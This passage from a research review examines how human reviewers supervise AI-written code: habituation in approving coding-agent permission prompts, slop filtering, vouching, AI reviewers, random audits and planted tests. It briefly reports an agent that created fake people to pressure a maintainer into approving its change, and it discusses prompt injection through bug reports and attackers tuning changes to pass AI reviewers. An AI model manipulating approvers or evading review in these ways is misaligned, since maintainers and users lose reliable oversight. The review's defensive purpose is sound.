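| Their own reasoning through critical cases is what most often satisfies them | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are what most often satisfies them | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Would block a change if they couldn't settle a remaining doubt in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |

Nearly two thirds of reviewers (64.9%) trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones at the outset. This trust gap was slightly smaller among those who had reviewed more AI-written changes, but the correlation was very weak (*ρ* = −0.13, *p* = 0.05), and the gap did not differ significantly between exposure groups.

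These answers describe intentions. A reviewer who sincerely plans to think through every critical case may not do so for the twelfth pull request of the day. Reviewers who have become less careful without noticing would give the same answers as those who haven't. The survey is better evidence that reviewers know about the danger than that they avoid it. Among the 158 people who said AI-written changes were harder to approve, 29% mentioned code that looks right but is subtly wrong, and 27% mentioned the size or volume of AI-written code.

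Experimental evidence is less reassuring. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. Labelling the revision as AI-written had no detectable effect, which suggests that the extra suspicion people report isn't enough to protect them. Greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions.

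After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that caused a visible failure, and sometimes had one that the available checks did not reveal. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident, even though many had run some checks. Some ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

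Neither the participants' confidence nor their visible activity showed whether they had checked the right thing, which matters for any attempt to measure habituation. However, they were supervising their own agent, which is a different job from reviewing a stranger's pull request.

Agarwal and colleagues studied practitioners' opinions because they couldn't explain what was happening from their own figures. They gathered 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, drew a sample of 3,100 that discussed code review, and used an AI model to label the claims in them. They then worked out by hand how people thought the causes were related. In the resulting theory, a heavier load makes people review less thoroughly, both directly and by reducing their motivation. Polished code makes them less vigilant, while scepticism has the opposite effect. Shallow reviewing also leaves people with a poorer understanding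 of the project, so their later reviews get worse even if their attention recovers.

That last mechanism could look like habituation in the data. Agarwal and colleagues present all this as a theory to test. The writers they sampled include many early adopters and companies with something to sell, and a belief repeated in 3,100 documents can still be false.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

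Coding agents can also ask for permission while they work, for example before running a command or changing a file. A developer may see dozens of these prompts a day, and they provide a much larger record of human approvals than pull requests do. Anthropic has published figures for its agent, Claude Code.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of the agent's requests. By August the rate was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The users, the agent and the kinds of request could all have changed between the two posts, so the increase may not reflect any change in people's habits.

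A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because if 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful person would approve 97% of them. Anthropic adds that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task. They evidently do object when they have a proposal to consider, though people reject plans for many reasons other than danger. A pull request is arguably more like a plan than a permission prompt.

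Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired to work on a coding task. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This is some of the best evidence that repeated approvals make people less careful, because the danger was equally clear whether the command came early or late. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who click through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach fifty. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest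 in showing that people do badly.

Testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts, so habituation during the session can explain only a small part of the failure. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from their normal work, or they may not have understood the commands. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) says that users of OpenAI's agent also approve commands they don't fully understand, and attributes this to lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue or both.

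Over longer periods, many people stop answering prompts altogether. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, a share that grew with experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble, which would be reasonable with a tool they know well. But users who turn off the prompts can object only by interrupting the agent, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision.

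Maintainers are under less pressure to approve a stranger's pull request, so the 5% figure doesn't carry over to code review. But it does give them less reason to rely on the developer who launched the agent, who may have approved its actions without checking what it was doing.

### Counting the defects that escape

Suppose a reviewer reads 100 of an agent's changes in January and another 100 in July, and approves every change in which they find no serious defect. The agent improves in the meantime, so that 10 changes contain a serious defect instead of 20. In this invented example, the reviewer either stays equally careful or becomes less so:

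| | January | July, equally careful | July, less careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a serious defect | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Defects caught | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Defects that escape | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Changes approved | 88 | 94 | 97 |
| Share of defects missed | 40% | 40% | 70% |

In both versions of July, approvals rise, the reviewer has fewer problems to comment on, and fewer defects escape than in January. A team that tracked only these figures would be pleased even if its reviewer had started missing 70% of defects. The share of defects missed distinguishes the two versions, provided that the defects in both months are equally hard to spot.

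The less careful reviewer might still be making a sensible choice, because slightly fewer defects reach users than in January and the reviewer may have saved many hours. Whether the lower effort is justified depends on how much harm the seven missed defects do and how the reviewer used the saved time.

To apply this to real projects, researchers could collect early and late changes by the same agents, including changes that maintainers rejected. Experienced developers could then look for serious defects in them without knowing the date of each change or the original decision. The researchers could compare how often the original reviewers missed early and late defects of similar kind and difficulty. Bug reports after merging would reveal some defects that the developers overlooked, but the researchers would need to follow early and late changes for the same length of time.

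A study would need about 390 defects from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 40% to 50% at the usual significance level. If one change in ten had a serious defect, the developers would have to read nearly 8,000 changes. Showing the same flawed changes to reviewers at different points in their experience would require far fewer changes and guarantee that their quality was the same in each period.

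Including human-written changes with comparable defects would make the result easier to interpret. If reviewers began to miss more defects only in the work of agents with good records, complacency would be the likely cause. If they missed more in everyone's work, habituation to reviewing in general, or overload, would be a better explanation. Researchers would again need to count security flaws separately from ordinary bugs.

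## Sorting contributions before a human reads them

When a project receives more changes than its reviewers can read properly, someone has to triage them by deciding which get human attention, in what order and how much. Maintainers have always done some of this by glancing down a list of titles, but many now also use written rules, automated checks and AI reviewers.

Projects sort contributions mainly by who sent them, what evidence comes with them, how risky the affected code is, and the results of automated checks or AI review. Any of these can save a lot of reading, but their value for security depends on how easily an attacker can get a harmful change classified as trusted.

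### What maintainers throw out

For their November 2026 study of AI slop, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in the title or with a label. After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 repositories, the oldest from July 2024. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May, and was 335 in July, when the data end.

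These counts are a minimum, because many maintainers close such pull requests without using the word "slop". The increase may partly reflect the word becoming popular. Two repositories, Transformers (a library for running AI models) and Click (a Python tool for building command-line programs), account for 42% of the sample.

Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 pull requests (0.6%) and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours. The low merge rate is expected because maintainers had called these pull requests slop. The median pull request changed 37 lines in two files, so a size limit would have stopped few of them. Contributors disclosed their use of AI from the start in 13.9% of cases and after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%.

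The researchers also recorded why maintainers and bots had flagged or closed each pull request. Some had several reasons. These are the most common ones, along with a few that bear on security or testing:

| Reason | Maintainers | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 439 | 0 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 0 |
| Made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 0 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 54 |
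| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 79 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 12 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |
| Failed to build | 42 | 0 |
| Might be malicious | 3 | 0 |

The researchers say that most of the pull requests got no explanation, but they counted only 439 such cases, about a quarter of the 1,779 pull requests still online when they read them. Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439. Closing a pull request without comment may be a sign of fatigue, as the researchers suggest, or a deliberate policy of not arguing with spammers. It saves maintainers time, but an honest contributor learns nothing from it.

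Maintainers suspected malice in only three cases, so filtering out slop is mostly quality control. It can still help reviewers catch attacks by leaving them more time for the remaining changes. In the earlier model, a reviewer with 600 minutes a week and 100 changes to read misses a harmful one 74% of the time. Suppose 25 of the changes are poor, and a filter removes 20 of them along with seven good ones. The remaining 73 get about eight minutes each instead of six, and the miss rate falls to 66%. That is a modest gain for rejecting seven useful contributions. It also assumes that the attacker's change gets through the filter, as a carefully prepared one probably would.

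### Rules about AI

Written policies give maintainers a quick reason to close a pull request. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) found AI policies in 245 of the 2,000 most popular GitHub repositories and added 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. Many also set conditions. Close human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code, is the most common (67.3%), while 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use and 43.4% hold the human contributor responsible for the change.

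An earlier study, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026), found that 78% of 118 policies allowed AI. The samples and categories differ, so the higher later figure doesn't prove that projects have become more permissive, but it doesn't suggest a move towards bans either. Hora and colleagues traced the history of 92 separate policy files and found that 84 date from 2026 and that maintainers had already revised about half of the 92.

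The policies also list 188 countermeasures against slop. The most common are closing pull requests with little or no review (91), banning people (39) and refusing contributions from fully autonomous agents (26). These figures count the measures projects threaten to take, not how often they take them.

Disclosure rules take little work to run, but they depend on honesty. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, offered the game engine Godot a small, tested bug fix and disclosed that he had used AI. Godot's maintainers rejected it under their guidelines. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he argues that such rules punish openness and push other contributors to keep quiet. An attacker would keep quiet anyway. Disclosure can still help a reviewer know what kinds of mistake to look for, and the rules give maintainers a clear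 reason to ban someone they catch lying.

### The evidence that comes with a change

Many reviewers now want evidence that a contributor has prepared a change before they start reading it. In the survey of 239 practitioners described in the previous section, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?*) also asked what an AI-written change must have before respondents review it in detail. Respondents chose passing automated tests (66.5%), a clear description (56.9%) and evidence that a known person would maintain the code (41.8%). Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria whoever or whatever wrote the change.

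Respondents' most common reason for postponing or skipping a review was a vague or generic AI-written description (64.9%). They also cited very large changes that the author hadn't split up and changes that altered the program's behaviour without adding tests (51.0% each).

Automated checks are popular because they take almost none of a reviewer's time. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) surveyed 229 open source practitioners. Of these, 73% said their projects were likely to adopt stricter automated checks, and 71% said their projects were likely to close submissions with obvious red flags without reading them. Such rules can exclude a newcomer who has found a real bug but can't work out how to run the project's tests.

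Checks made before human review are only a small obstacle to a deliberate attacker, who can run the tests before submitting. AI tools will also write the clear description and the missing tests. On a mailing list that Afroz and colleagues studied, one person who mentors new contributors described AI-generated screenshots of an interface that didn't exist. Evidence that the project can reproduce is worth more, such as a test that fails without the change and passes with it. Even that shows only that the change fixes the stated bug, not what else it does.

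When judging newcomers, respondents cared more about behaviour during the review than about reputation. A professional response to feedback was highly or extremely influential for 82.4% of respondents, evidence of testing for 81.2%, and an active GitHub profile for only 23.4%. Rahman and colleagues argue that it is hard to respond well to feedback without understanding the change.

A good conversation during review is still some evidence that the code will improve, but it is weaker evidence about who is behind the code than it was before coding agents. De Icaza describes contributors who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces. A better model will produce a polite and competent answer, but the contributor may still understand nothing. In the incident that AISI investigated, an agent created fake people to press the maintainer for approval.

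### Who sent the change

Sorting by contributor can save more time than asking for evidence, because a maintainer doesn't have to open the change. For example, one bot in the slop study flagged new accounts and accounts that had copied unusually many repositories within a day.

Vouching is a stricter version. Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch in February 2026. According to its description on Ecosyste.ms, people need someone to vouch for them before they can interact with certain parts of a project, and each project chooses which parts. Maintainers can also denounce people, which blocks them. Projects can combine their lists, so someone trusted in one can start with some trust in another, according to It's FOSS's *Mitchell Hashimoto Launches 'Vouch' to Fight AI Slop in Open Source Ecosystem*.

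Requiring new contributors to have someone vouch for them should work well against a careless stranger who sends the same kind of patch to fifty projects, because getting vouched for at fifty projects is far more trouble than generating fifty patches. It would not have stopped the attacker behind the xz backdoor, whose years of useful work would have persuaded almost anyone to vouch for them.

AI makes that kind of record easier to build. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that an agent calling itself Kai Gritun emailed Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB. It said it was an autonomous AI agent, mentioned six or more merged pull requests on another project, and offered to contribute. Lawson's employer, the security company Socket, warned that agents able to build reputations this way could help prepare supply chain attacks. Offering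 to help isn't an attack, and this agent disclosed that it was an AI, but one that hid this could build the same record. People were farming reputation before this too, and Socket had earlier passed on a warning from the Open Source Security Foundation about accounts that made useless contributions to look established.

Sharing lists increases the damage from a mistake. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of fooling any one project into vouching for them, independently of the others. If 20 projects accept each other's vouches, fooling one gets the attacker into all of them, and the chance of fooling at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If projects also share denouncements, one unfair accusation could shut a person out of every project on the network.

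Projects can avoid some of this by using a vouch only to decide who may submit changes. The danger is greater when reviewers also read a vouched contributor's code less carefully. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 39% of practitioners thought their projects were likely to require verified identities or endorsements. Far more favoured automated checks.

### What newcomers lose

Sorting by contributor is hardest on people who have no record yet. Afroz and colleagues analysed more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 widely used projects. In 2025, the share of one-time contributors' pull requests that were merged was 18% (about nine percentage points) lower than expected from the 2023 and 2024 trend, compared with about 3% lower for repeat contributors.

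The study had no comparison group unaffected by AI, so it can't show that AI caused the drop. The lower merge rate also doesn't show that maintainers became unfair, because the contributions may have been worse. But a newcomer's good patch now arrives among many bad ones, and a hurried maintainer may not look closely enough to tell the difference.

A project that protects its reviewers by turning away all newcomers also loses some future maintainers, so it may later have too few reviewers, which is itself a security problem. The immediate loss of code is smaller. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular projects but wrote under 2% of the commits (saved sets of changes).

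Projects can be strict without shutting people out. When respondents suspected that a newcomer had sent unexamined AI output, 55.6% favoured asking the person to show that they understood the change before reviewing it, while 12.6% favoured closing apparently unmodified AI output. Many considered stricter treatment fair if it was a response to missing effort rather than to AI use itself. Rahman and colleagues suggest that projects tell people what is missing and let them reopen the pull request once they have supplied it. In *You can contribute if you*, an analysis of AI policies, Robles and German (2026) point out that AI can also open a project to people who would otherwise lack the language or technical knowledge to contribute.

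### How risky the code is

A project can judge the risk of a change without knowing anything about its author. A change to the code that checks passwords could do great harm, whether it comes from a stranger or a trusted colleague.

Reviewers already review some kinds of code much more strictly than others. If the automated tests had passed, 66.9% of the 239 practitioners would probably accept an AI-written change to documentation without asking for more explanation, but only 5.4% would do so for login code and other security-sensitive code. The gap was also large for human-written changes, with figures of 85.4% and 8.4%. Respondents answered about human-written changes first, and the wording of the two questions differed slightly, so the effect of AI authorship may be smaller than these figures suggest.

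Suppose two pull requests are waiting at a project that handles website logins. One rewrites 600 lines of documentation. The other changes eight lines in the function that decides whether a login has expired. Each has the same small chance of hiding a harmful change, but one in the login code would do 100 times as much damage. The reviewer has 40 minutes for both, notices problems at the rate in the earlier model, and merges each change unless they find a problem in it.

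| How the reviewer divides the time | Login change | Documentation | Expected damage that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of lines | 0.5 minutes | 39.5 minutes | 97% |
| Equally | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 37% |
| By risk | 40 minutes | 0 minutes | 14% |

The last column shows each change's share of the damage to expect if the reviewer merged both unread. Under this formula, the reviewer should spend 92 minutes on the login change before opening the documentation. The login change is only eight lines, but tracing every part of the program that relies on them could easily take that long.

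The reviewer could leave the documentation unmerged until next week with little harm. The eight-line login change may be more urgent, because it might fix a flaw that attackers already know about. Sorting by risk therefore puts it first, although the documentation pull request is 75 times as long.

The same approach can help with a full queue. If ten of a week's 100 changes touch sensitive code, the reviewer could spend 30 minutes on each of those and divide the other 300 minutes among the remaining 90. The reviewer would then miss a harmful change among the ten 22% of the time instead of 74%, a much bigger improvement than the slop filter's. But the reviewer would miss a harmful change among the other 90 about 85% of the time.

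An attacker would therefore try to look harmless. The xz attacker hid part of the backdoor in files that appeared to be test data. A new line in an installation guide could send users to a malicious download, and a pull request with "documentation" in its title could also change the script that builds the program. Projects need to sort each contribution by the files it changes and what those files can affect, rather than by its title. In the example with two pull requests, the reviewer should start moving time from the login change to the documentation change once the documentation change is about 14 times as likely to hide something.

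Risk sorting also delays some honest contributors. Newcomers often begin with low-risk work such as documentation or translations, so they may wait longest for a reply. Automated checks and a quick look could be enough for many of these changes, as long as nobody mistakes the quick look for a security review.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer reads the change and posts comments, usually within minutes. Maintainers can use it to send obvious mistakes back to the author, summarise a long change, or decide which pull requests need human attention first. De Icaza, who estimates that about 80% of SwiftTerm's pull requests involve AI, runs two AI reviewers before reading any patch line by line. These reviewers regularly find design flaws and rare side effects that would take hours to trace by hand.

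The largest set of opinions comes from *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of these, 82% had used AI for review. Among those who answered questions about its effects, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made them worse. On speed, 68% said it had made their reviews faster and 11% said it had made them slower.

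Yet people who used AI to review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than people who didn't. This is probably because the busiest reviewers were the most eager to try it, but the survey still doesn't support the idea that AI review solves overload by itself.

Developers also reported how often they ran into particular problems with AI review. These are the shares who did so at least half the time:

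| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| AI comments missed some important issues | 54% |
| Worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% |
| AI comments were nitpicking | 42% |
| AI comments were inaccurate | 35% |

These figures are impressions, not error rates. In particular, people can't report that an AI reviewer missed a flaw if they missed it too. The earlier results from curl, whose team confirmed only five of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanning service reported, come closer to measuring false comments. But they don't show how many vulnerabilities the scanner missed. To measure that, researchers would have to give AI reviewers realistic changes with known flaws, preferably ones that someone had tried to hide.

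### A reason to stop looking

Whether an AI reviewer makes a project safer depends partly on what the human does next. Suppose it catches half of all harmful changes, and a person who skims each change for six minutes catches 26%, as in the earlier model. Suppose also that the two make their mistakes independently. The 50% is invented, but it shows what is at stake:

| | Ordinary harmful change missed | Change designed to get past the AI missed |
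|---|---|---|
| Person skims, no AI | 74% | 74% |
| AI reviews, person still skims | 37% | 74% |
| AI reviews, person stops reading | 50% | 100% |

The AI reviewer alone is better at catching ordinary mistakes than the overloaded person alone, so a project concerned mainly with accidents could reasonably let it handle most of the reading. But this would remove the project's only remaining check against deliberate attacks. Many AI reviewers are available to anyone, so an attacker can test a change on them in advance and may also find ways to influence the verdict.

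The 37% is probably optimistic, because people and AI may tend to miss the same flaws. If the person caught only flaws that the AI also caught, the second row would be no better than the third for ordinary mistakes. A person who has seen a clean AI review may also stop skimming before the six minutes are up. Nearly half of the developers in the survey often worried about this, and in the experiment described earlier, developers who started from an AI review mostly commented on the places it had mentioned.

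One precaution is to let an AI reviewer raise the priority of a change or send it back, but never approve it. A mistake by the AI would then waste someone's time without removing the human check. Similarly, Robles and German recommend that maintainers may use AI to sort and evaluate contributions as long as an accountable person makes the decision. It would also help if reviewers formed their own view of sensitive changes before seeing the AI's comments, though AI would then save them less time.

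Newman and colleagues found strong support for having authors check their own work, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to read it. This puts the effort back on the person who created the change. It suits a company, where colleagues want the change to work, and it should also reduce careless mistakes in open source projects. It would not screen out attackers, who would willingly do the check.

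### Agent teams that handle the whole queue

Some projects have built teams of agents to process incoming contributions. MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, describes one at Vercel, a web hosting company. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had more than 1,000 open issues (bug reports and requests) and almost 800 open pull requests by late June. One agent reproduces a reported bug, a second writes a fix and a third reviews it. A person then decides whether to merge it. Four weeks after the launch, Vercel said the system wrote 25% to 35% of merged pull requests and closed 70% to 80% of issues.

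The web framework Astro uses agents in a similar way. Before a maintainer looks at an issue, the agents try to reproduce it and ask the person who reported it to confirm that a suggested fix works. Astro's creator, Fred Schott, told MacManus that issues had arrived faster than the team could handle them for five years, and that this had changed completely within six months.

Vercel engineer Lars Grammel prefers the company's own agents to the community's because the team knows their instructions and can see how often they have succeeded at a certain kind of bug. That knowledge is a better basis for trust than a polished description from a stranger whose agent could be running under any instructions. Having the project's agents write the fix also has a security advantage, because an outsider can then influence the code only through the bug report instead of choosing the exact lines.

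However, agents have to read that report, so an attacker can still attempt prompt injection. The maintainers also approve a steady stream of tidy changes from a familiar source with a good record, and complacency is most likely under those conditions. Vercel's figures cover merged changes and closed issues, but not how many faulty fixes got through or how long anyone spent reading a fix before merging it.

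## Random audits and planted test cases

Random audits and planted test cases can measure what reviewers miss, while sorting a queue only determines which changes get careful reading. Vercel, for instance, could estimate how many faulty fixes its staff approve by having someone carefully reread a random sample of merged fixes. A project can also plant changes with known flaws among real ones and count how many its reviewers catch.

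### Three ways to use a sample

Reviewing only a random sample of incoming changes, and merging the rest unread if the sample looks good, works less well for code than for factory goods such as screws. A sample of screws is informative because the same machine made them all. If an inspector checks 50 screws from a batch of 10,000 and finds nothing wrong, the batch could easily still contain 300 bad ones, but a customer can throw those away. Pull requests come from many different authors, so 20 good ones are weak evidence about the next, and a single backdoor can endanger every user.

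Random audits are safer when they add to ordinary review instead of replacing it. Every change gets a basic review, and a random few also get a deep audit before merging. In a deep audit, someone might run the code, trace where its inputs come from and ask the author to explain it.

Auditors could also sample changes that are already merged. This doesn't delay contributors, but users may install harmful code before an auditor looks at it. Auditing shortly before each release avoids much of that risk, because few people run the code before it's released.

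### One attempt or ten

Suppose a project audits 20% of changes at random, and its audits catch 80% of the harmful changes they cover. Ignoring the basic review, a single harmful change has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% chance of being caught. If someone submits ten harmful changes and the outcomes are independent, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or 83%.

On average, about five harmful changes would get past the audits before the auditors caught one, so random audits offer little protection against an attacker who needs to succeed only once. They work better against a coding agent that keeps making the same dangerous mistake, because once the auditors catch the mistake, the maintainers can search the agent's earlier changes for other instances.

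The 83% figure also assumes that the chance of recognising an attack is independent from one audit to the next. If auditors instead always recognise 80% of the tricks an attacker might use and never recognise the other 20%, an attacker who uses one trick ten times has a 71% chance of being caught.

Whether audits deter attackers depends on what they would lose if caught. In the mathematical model in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), the attacker is penalized only if the defender audits the target under attack. With a 16% chance of being caught, an attack is worthwhile on average unless the penalty is more than about five times the gain. Audits should therefore deter an employee or long-standing contributor, who could lose a job or a reputation, more than a stranger with a throwaway account, who would lose almost nothing.

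Random audits are best at detecting widespread problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that people at AI companies explain selected pieces of their work to auditors without AI help. If they would fail 25% of such audits, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a 5% failure rate, the same chance requires 90 audits. If one code change in 1,000 were harmful, a project would need to audit about 4,600 random changes for a 99% chance of catching at least one, even if its auditors never missed anything.

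The proposal is untested, but a project could adapt it by asking reviewers to explain a few of the changes they had approved. The proposal cites an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation. Reviewers might therefore be more careful even if the audits catch few attacks.

### A long look at a few or a quick look at everything

Deep audits take time from other reviewing. In the earlier model, a 30-minute audit has a 78% chance of catching a harmful change, but 20 of them would use up the reviewer's 600 minutes. If the reviewer instead audited ten changes for 30 minutes each and divided the other 300 minutes among the remaining 90, the chance of catching the harmful change would be 22%, compared with 26% for skimming all 100 equally.

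The comparison changes if a reviewer can't notice the flaw without first spending ten minutes understanding the change. Skimming everything for six minutes would then catch nothing, while ten random audits would catch the harmful change about 6% of the time. To do better, a project worried about such flaws would need to choose its audits by risk or find more reviewers.

Cervical screening programmes faced a similar choice when they checked slides that a first reader had called normal. Castanon (2020), in *Technological advances*, describes how British guidance came to favour a 60-second recheck of all these slides over a full second reading of 10%, because the quick recheck was as good at preventing missed abnormalities. At least two laboratories in Wales also mixed in slides known to be abnormal to test whether the quick recheck worked.

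A second look can also measure the first reader's performance. In *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, a Montreal laboratory gave 51,792 routine smears an extra look of 45 to 90 seconds and used the results to estimate how many abnormal slides each screener caught. Smears from high-risk clinics skipped this step and always went to a pathologist. Similarly, if a second code reviewer finds ten flaws and the first caught six of them, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 60% for flaws of that kind. But a quick second look can't measure how often reviewers miss flaws that take an hour to understand.

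### When the attacker knows the policy

Open source projects do much of their work in public, so an attacker may know how they choose changes to audit. Inspection games are mathematical models of this situation. A defender with a limited number of inspections commits to a policy, and the attacker learns the policy and chooses the best response. *Audit Games* (2013) uses the example of a hospital that checks whether employees looked at patients' records improperly. It argues that audits, like encryption, should work even when everyone knows the method.

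The attacker may know that 20% of changes get an audit, but must not be able to predict which ones. A project should therefore wait until a change arrives to decide at random whether to audit it, and keep that decision if the contributor withdraws and resubmits the change.

In an invented example, 10 of a week's 100 changes touch sensitive code. The project has time for 20 audits, and an audit of a harmful change has an 80% chance of catching it. A successful attack is worth 3 to the attacker through sensitive code and 1 through other code. A caught attacker gets nothing.

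| Audit policy | Sensitive changes audited | Other changes audited | Attacker's average gain, sensitive code | Attacker's average gain, other code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate for all | 20% | 20% | 2.52 | 0.84 |
| Every sensitive change | 100% | 11% | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Balanced | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An attacker who knows the policy will attack where the gain is larger. Auditing every sensitive change cuts the attacker's best available gain from 2.52 to 0.91 and raises the chance of catching a single attack on sensitive code from 16% to 80%. The balanced policy, the best possible in this example, reduces the gain by only another 0.01, so a project that can identify its sensitive code doesn't need to solve the game exactly.

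Real projects have to guess what each attack is worth, and their auditors aren't interchangeable. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to check certain targets. If only one maintainer understands a project's encryption code, an attacker could wait until that person is on holiday. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) models database auditing with several types of alert. It limits how much of the budget each type can use and randomises the order in which auditors check the types, so an attacker can't count on any type being left until last.

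A flood of changes weakens audits too. If the project can audit only 20 changes a week and an attacker adds 100 harmless changes to the usual 100, the audit rate falls from 20% to 10% and the chance of catching a single harmful change falls from 16% to 8%. Keeping the rate at 20% would double the auditors' work. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of problem from security games, a related family of models about patrols and inspections in which costs don't rise with the number of attackers.

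### Planted targets in the laboratory

People tend to miss rare targets, and planting more targets should reduce that tendency. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments on students.

In the first, 102 students searched for a T among similar-looking Ls. Only 10% of the real displays contained a T, and students got no feedback on the real displays. During one part of the session, the researchers added 50 displays to the 250 real ones. For about half of the students, all 50 contained a T and were scattered among the real displays. The rest saw the extra displays in one batch, half of them with a T. After each extra display, students learned from a message whether it had contained a T, and a red circle marked any T. Both methods helped students find more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms.

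In the second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. The more often a letter appeared among the planted targets, the more students improved at finding it.

An eye-tracking experiment suggested why. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often, but did not examine more shapes in total. A final experiment found that planted targets helped even without feedback, though students who received feedback did better overall. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work mainly by making people expect those particular targets.

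If the same is true of code, planting changes with missing password checks would teach reviewers to look for that flaw but would not help them find a backdoor hidden in test data. The planted letters also matched the real targets exactly. There was one planted display for every three to five real ones, and few projects could accept fake pull requests at that rate.

### Fake weapons in airport luggage

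Many airports test screeners during real work with threat image projection systems, which insert a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When a screener reports something, the system immediately shows whether it was fake. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the fake image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. It compared screeners' scores on these images with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. Scores on planted images therefore reflect some real detection ability, although screeners did worse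 on the covert tests than on the planted images.

A system that measures performance may not improve it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that hadn't. But much of the performance data is classified, so the benefit is hard to check.

Code reviewers would see too few planted tests to give each reviewer a useful score. Buser and colleagues estimate that an airport screener needs to see an average of 125 planted images for a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for a first indication. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Decisions that affect a screener need a reliability of at least 0.8, which takes 214 images. The airport planted images in about 2.9% of bags. At that rate, the median reviewer in the study by Yu and colleagues, who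 did 17 reviews in seven months, would see an average of about 0.5 planted tests in that time. Even someone who reviews 20 changes a week would take about four years to see 125.

A project could still measure its reviewers as a group. If they caught 30 of 50 planted flaws, their estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 74%. This estimate is imprecise, but most projects have none.

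Separate practice sessions might be a quicker way to assess individual reviewers. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, tested 141 students on letter searches. Students who did well when half of the displays contained a target also tended to do well when only 10% did (*r* = 0.67). If this holds for code review, a short exercise using code with many planted flaws could help identify people who are good at finding rare ones.

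Planted images also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About 34% contained visible signs of editing or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise fakes may start searching for signs of editing instead of weapons. Reviewers could recognise a planted pull request just as easily if it came from an unfamiliar account or contained a textbook flaw.

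### Catch trials compared with a second reader

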